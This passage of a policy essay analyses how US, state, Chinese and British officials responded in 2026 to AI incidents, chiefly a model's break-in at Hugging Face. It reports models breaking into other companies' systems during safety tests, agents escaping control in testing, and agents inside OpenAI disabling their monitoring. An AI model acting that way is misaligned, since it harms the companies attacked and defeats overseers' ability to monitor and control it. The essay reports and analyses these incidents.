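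OpenAI's own response was more concrete. It locked away the model most responsible, delayed training runs for its frontier models and restricted internet access. This gives some support to the people who told Soares in 2022 that companies are the natural audience for a warning shot. The companies also had more than one warning. Fortune (2026) reported that in early August Meta became the third major developer, after OpenAI and Anthropic, to disclose that a model had broken into another company's systems during a safety test.

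### From a "hoax" to guardrails and back

Public alarm grew again in September. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on about the 8th, and his warning had more than 70 million views by the next day, according to the public television station TPT. The heads of several leading AI companies called for slower development after the summer's hacks.

On 14 September President Trump dismissed fears that AI would destroy humanity, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*. The remark came six days after Coxon's resignation, but there is no clear evidence that the resignation prompted it. A week later Trump posted that he was "not going to stifle Growth" and compared worries about AI to worries about climate change, which he also considers false. Johnson (2026), in *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation*, presents the post as a defence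 of the president's policy after the summer's hacks, but Trump's own argument was about China and economic growth. He added that the Justice Department would "rein things in" if necessary, but didn't say what a company would have to do for it to step in.

On 4 October Trump announced a task force on AI under the national intelligence director, Jay Clayton, the Washington Examiner reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The name doesn't make its purpose clear, since Trump uses "super intelligence" for something he wants to encourage. Under an intelligence chief, the task force could as easily study Chinese progress as American accidents. The announcement was still a notable step, because Trump had used the word "hoax" 20 days earlier.

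In early November Trump said, "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*). Neither remark is clearly connected to a particular incident. The midterm elections fell between 14 September and 19 November, and Trump also had talks with China to prepare for, so he had several possible reasons to change his tone.

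The four statements and the task force can be crudely scored as either dismissive of the danger or open to acting on it. In order, they are dismissive, dismissive, open, open and dismissive, which makes two changes of direction in 66 days. Five coin tosses would also produce two changes on average, so the sequence alone can't show that any event moved Trump. He can also change his mind quickly without a new demonstration. When Axios (2026) asked him in June whether he saw Anthropic or its chief executive as a national security threat, he replied, "not now, but a week ago, maybe".

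Trump's policy changed less than his tone. In September, he said the government would be careful. In November he accepted guardrails with a condition about China, and even when he rejected robust regulation, he promised to manage the dangers. All of these statements except "hoax" would fit a fairly consistent position: AI has some dangers, the government will handle them case by case, and nothing should cause the United States to lose its lead.

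Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, one of the first officials alarmed by Mythos, was by now recommending lawsuits. He told Congress that the government shouldn't give AI companies the liability exemption they wanted, because making them pay for harm was the best guarantee of safety. Liability does constrain companies, but it suits accidents better than catastrophes, since damages come only after the harm and only if someone can pay them. Former president Barack Obama objected in September that the country doesn't regulate airlines, drugs or food that way.

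### The campaign against Amodei

Some of the president's allies wanted to discredit the people raising the alarm. In late September, a memo circulated in the White House attacking effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has long funded AI safety work. A Trump political adviser from outside the government wrote it, according to *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026). The adviser claimed that the movement "built the AI-doom pipeline" and named Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as one of its founders. Amodei has denied being a member.

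The campaign followed Amodei's repeated warnings about AI and came shortly before the midterms. Curi and Caputo's sources said that Trump's surrogates considered him an easy target because of his politics and his focus on safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had also called for slower development, but the people behind the memo and their allies concentrated on Amodei, who already had a bad relationship with the White House. The quarrel began before September's alarm. In August, Sacks had accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", after the offices that issue American driving licences. Amodei replied that the public's distrust of AI came from a "crisis of trust" and that leaders' warnings weren't the main cause, according to Fortune (2026).

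Grace had noted that concern about a danger can become identified with one political side. The memo was an attempt to make this happen to AI safety by associating it with veganism, abortion and rights for "digital minds". If the attempt succeeded, Republican officials would find it more embarrassing to sound worried, whatever the next incident looked like. The 15 Republican attorneys general and the bipartisan bills in Congress suggest that concern about AI had not become partisan by the time the memo appeared.

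### California goes to court

California took the strongest action that officials clearly tied to the Hugging Face break-in. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation in September, subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September and sued on 16 November, 118 days after OpenAI disclosed its role. The suit uses the state's existing laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them.

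The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 to the public. If that is right, officials and voters had been reacting to only about a third of the incidents. The suit also cites OpenAI's early October report that agents working inside the company had disabled monitoring. The July break-in started the investigation, and later disclosures strengthened the case.

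California also wants up to $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation it proves. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each defendant, the penalty would be at most $400,000. It could be far larger if the court counted a violation for every user OpenAI misled. Either way, an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the fine.

OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI developer has found. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The state's case is stronger if OpenAI should have expected the break-in, but a foreseeable attack fits oddly with the idea of a wake-up moment, in which an event surprises everyone.

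Bonta could act under existing law, as US regulators did when they changed reactor rules after Three Mile Island. A state can respond to an event this way even when the federal government is hostile or indifferent, but a suit against one company doesn't bind the others, and a court may take years to decide it.

### Beijing, Shenzhen and Manchester

After a summit in September, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise had wished for such a channel. It would be useful after an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, but the announcement followed a scheduled meeting of leaders, and no single incident clearly caused it. The dialogue was also not entirely new, since the two governments had held talks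 on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024.

Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Shenzhen in November. According to the columnist Catherine Thorbecke in *The AI arms race has a new front*, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's government called for keeping AI "always under human control" in its account. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. The Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. President Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, so the agreement Bessent described would extend that commitment. Without a text, it is hard to say how much either government has promised.

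Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, made a broader appeal on 30 November. *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by his office, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His reason was a forecast that AI might soon start improving itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Burnham will also chair a new cabinet committee on AI.

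That is a change of stance, but the measure that came with it is small. The change didn't produce the domestic law that a parliamentary committee had requested in September, because Burnham wants international principles first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*. His government had already declined to introduce a bill that autumn. The G20 includes China and the United States, whose president had rejected robust regulation 11 days earlier, so a text that all members could accept may not require much.

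### Weak encryption and a replacement on the shelf

The quickest response of the period concerned cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI revealed that unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, the companies said they had told the US government first. They named no algorithms, withheld their methods and said the public faced no immediate threat.

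Officials had acted at least three days before the public had the companies' explanation, though it isn't clear how long they had known. On 2 December the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to newer cryptography. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the Americans had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, as The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*.

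Several things made this easier than responding to the break-in. The warning was specific, and government mathematicians could check it without trusting either company. It went to agencies whose job is to protect codes, so nobody had to persuade a president or work out which department was responsible. Most important, a replacement already existed. The US standards agency had published its first standards for cryptography that resists quantum computers in August 2024, and the NSA had been working to a timetable for the switch since 2022. The companies said the weaknesses didn't affect those standards, so officials only had to tell people to make the agreed switch sooner.

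No powerful group wants to keep weak encryption either, although replacing it costs money and many organisations had put it off. A limit on training frontier models, by contrast, would have many opponents.

Under a strict definition, this may not count as a wake-up moment about AI, because officials changed their view of how long existing codes would stay safe. Their advice does not restrict the models that found the weaknesses, and an agency might have given the same advice if the proof had come from a human mathematician. The two companies also responded to the weaknesses in the codes, by moving their own switch to the first half of 2027.

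### Conversion, drift or oscillation

If the summer had converted officials, they would have adopted a new view of AI, kept it, and acted on it. Drift would be slow movement in one direction, and oscillation would be repeated swings with little lasting change. The main reactions since July compare as follows.

| Date | Reaction | Connected event | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 July | Kill-switch and audit bills in the House | Hugging Face break-in | Proposals |
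| 3 August | 15 states tell OpenAI to stop its tests | Hugging Face break-in | Demand |
| 14 September | Trump uses the word "hoax" | None clear | Stance |
| 21 September | Trump refuses to "stifle Growth" | Summer's hacks, in one reporter's account | Stance |
| Late September | Memo against Amodei | His warnings and the midterms | Campaign |
| September | US–China dialogue and incident channel | A summit | Agreement |
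| 4 October | Super Intelligence Force | None clear | New body |
| Early November | Trump accepts guardrails | None clear | Stance |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | Hugging Face break-in and later disclosures | Lawsuit |
| November | Trump and Xi discuss "joint guardrails" | A summit | Stance, no detailed text |
| 19 November | Trump opposes robust regulation | None clear | Stance |
| 30 November | Burnham's appeal and cabinet committee | A forecast about self-improving AI | Stance, new body |
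| 2 December | NSA urges faster change of cryptography | AI-found weaknesses | Advice |

The record doesn't look like conversion, because no country in the table adopted a binding limit on AI development, and the president whose agreement matters most opposed robust regulation at the end of November. His statements oscillated, but the institutions around him look more like drift. In March the White House wanted to leave companies largely alone, and by December it had a testing framework, a task force and a channel to Beijing. The president didn't withdraw any of them when he rejected regulation on 19 November. Downs would have expected this, since new bodies tend to outlast the mood in which leaders create them. But the framework is voluntary, and a task force can exist for years without doing much.

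State officials and members of Congress moved more steadily towards restraint, and their reactions are also the easiest to connect to the break-in. They may have been steadier partly because they have less responsibility for the race with China. A state attorney general risks little by demanding that OpenAI stop a test, whereas a president who ordered the same thing would have to answer for any lead the country lost.

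OpenAI's disclosure came 137 days before 5 December. The *Exxon Valdez* law took about 17 months and the Montreal Protocol 28, so it is too early to treat the lack of a federal law as a failure. It is also too early to call the new bodies durable, because Peters and Hogwood needed decades of records to see what remained after a peak.

The steady run of incidents makes it especially hard to tell how quickly the alarm fades. In the invented example of fading pressure, a country that gained 10 points a month and lost a fifth of its total each month stayed at about 50. A country that gains 25 points a month and loses half its total would also stay at about 50, because the level depends only on the monthly gain divided by the share lost. Polls would show the same result for both countries until the incidents stopped. After one month without an incident, the first would fall to 40 and the second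 to 25.

Every month in the second half of 2026 brought a new cause for alarm. The break-in happened in July, Meta made its disclosure in August, Coxon resigned in September, and OpenAI reported in October that agents had disabled their monitors. In November OpenAI published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise, and the cryptographic weaknesses followed in the first week of December.
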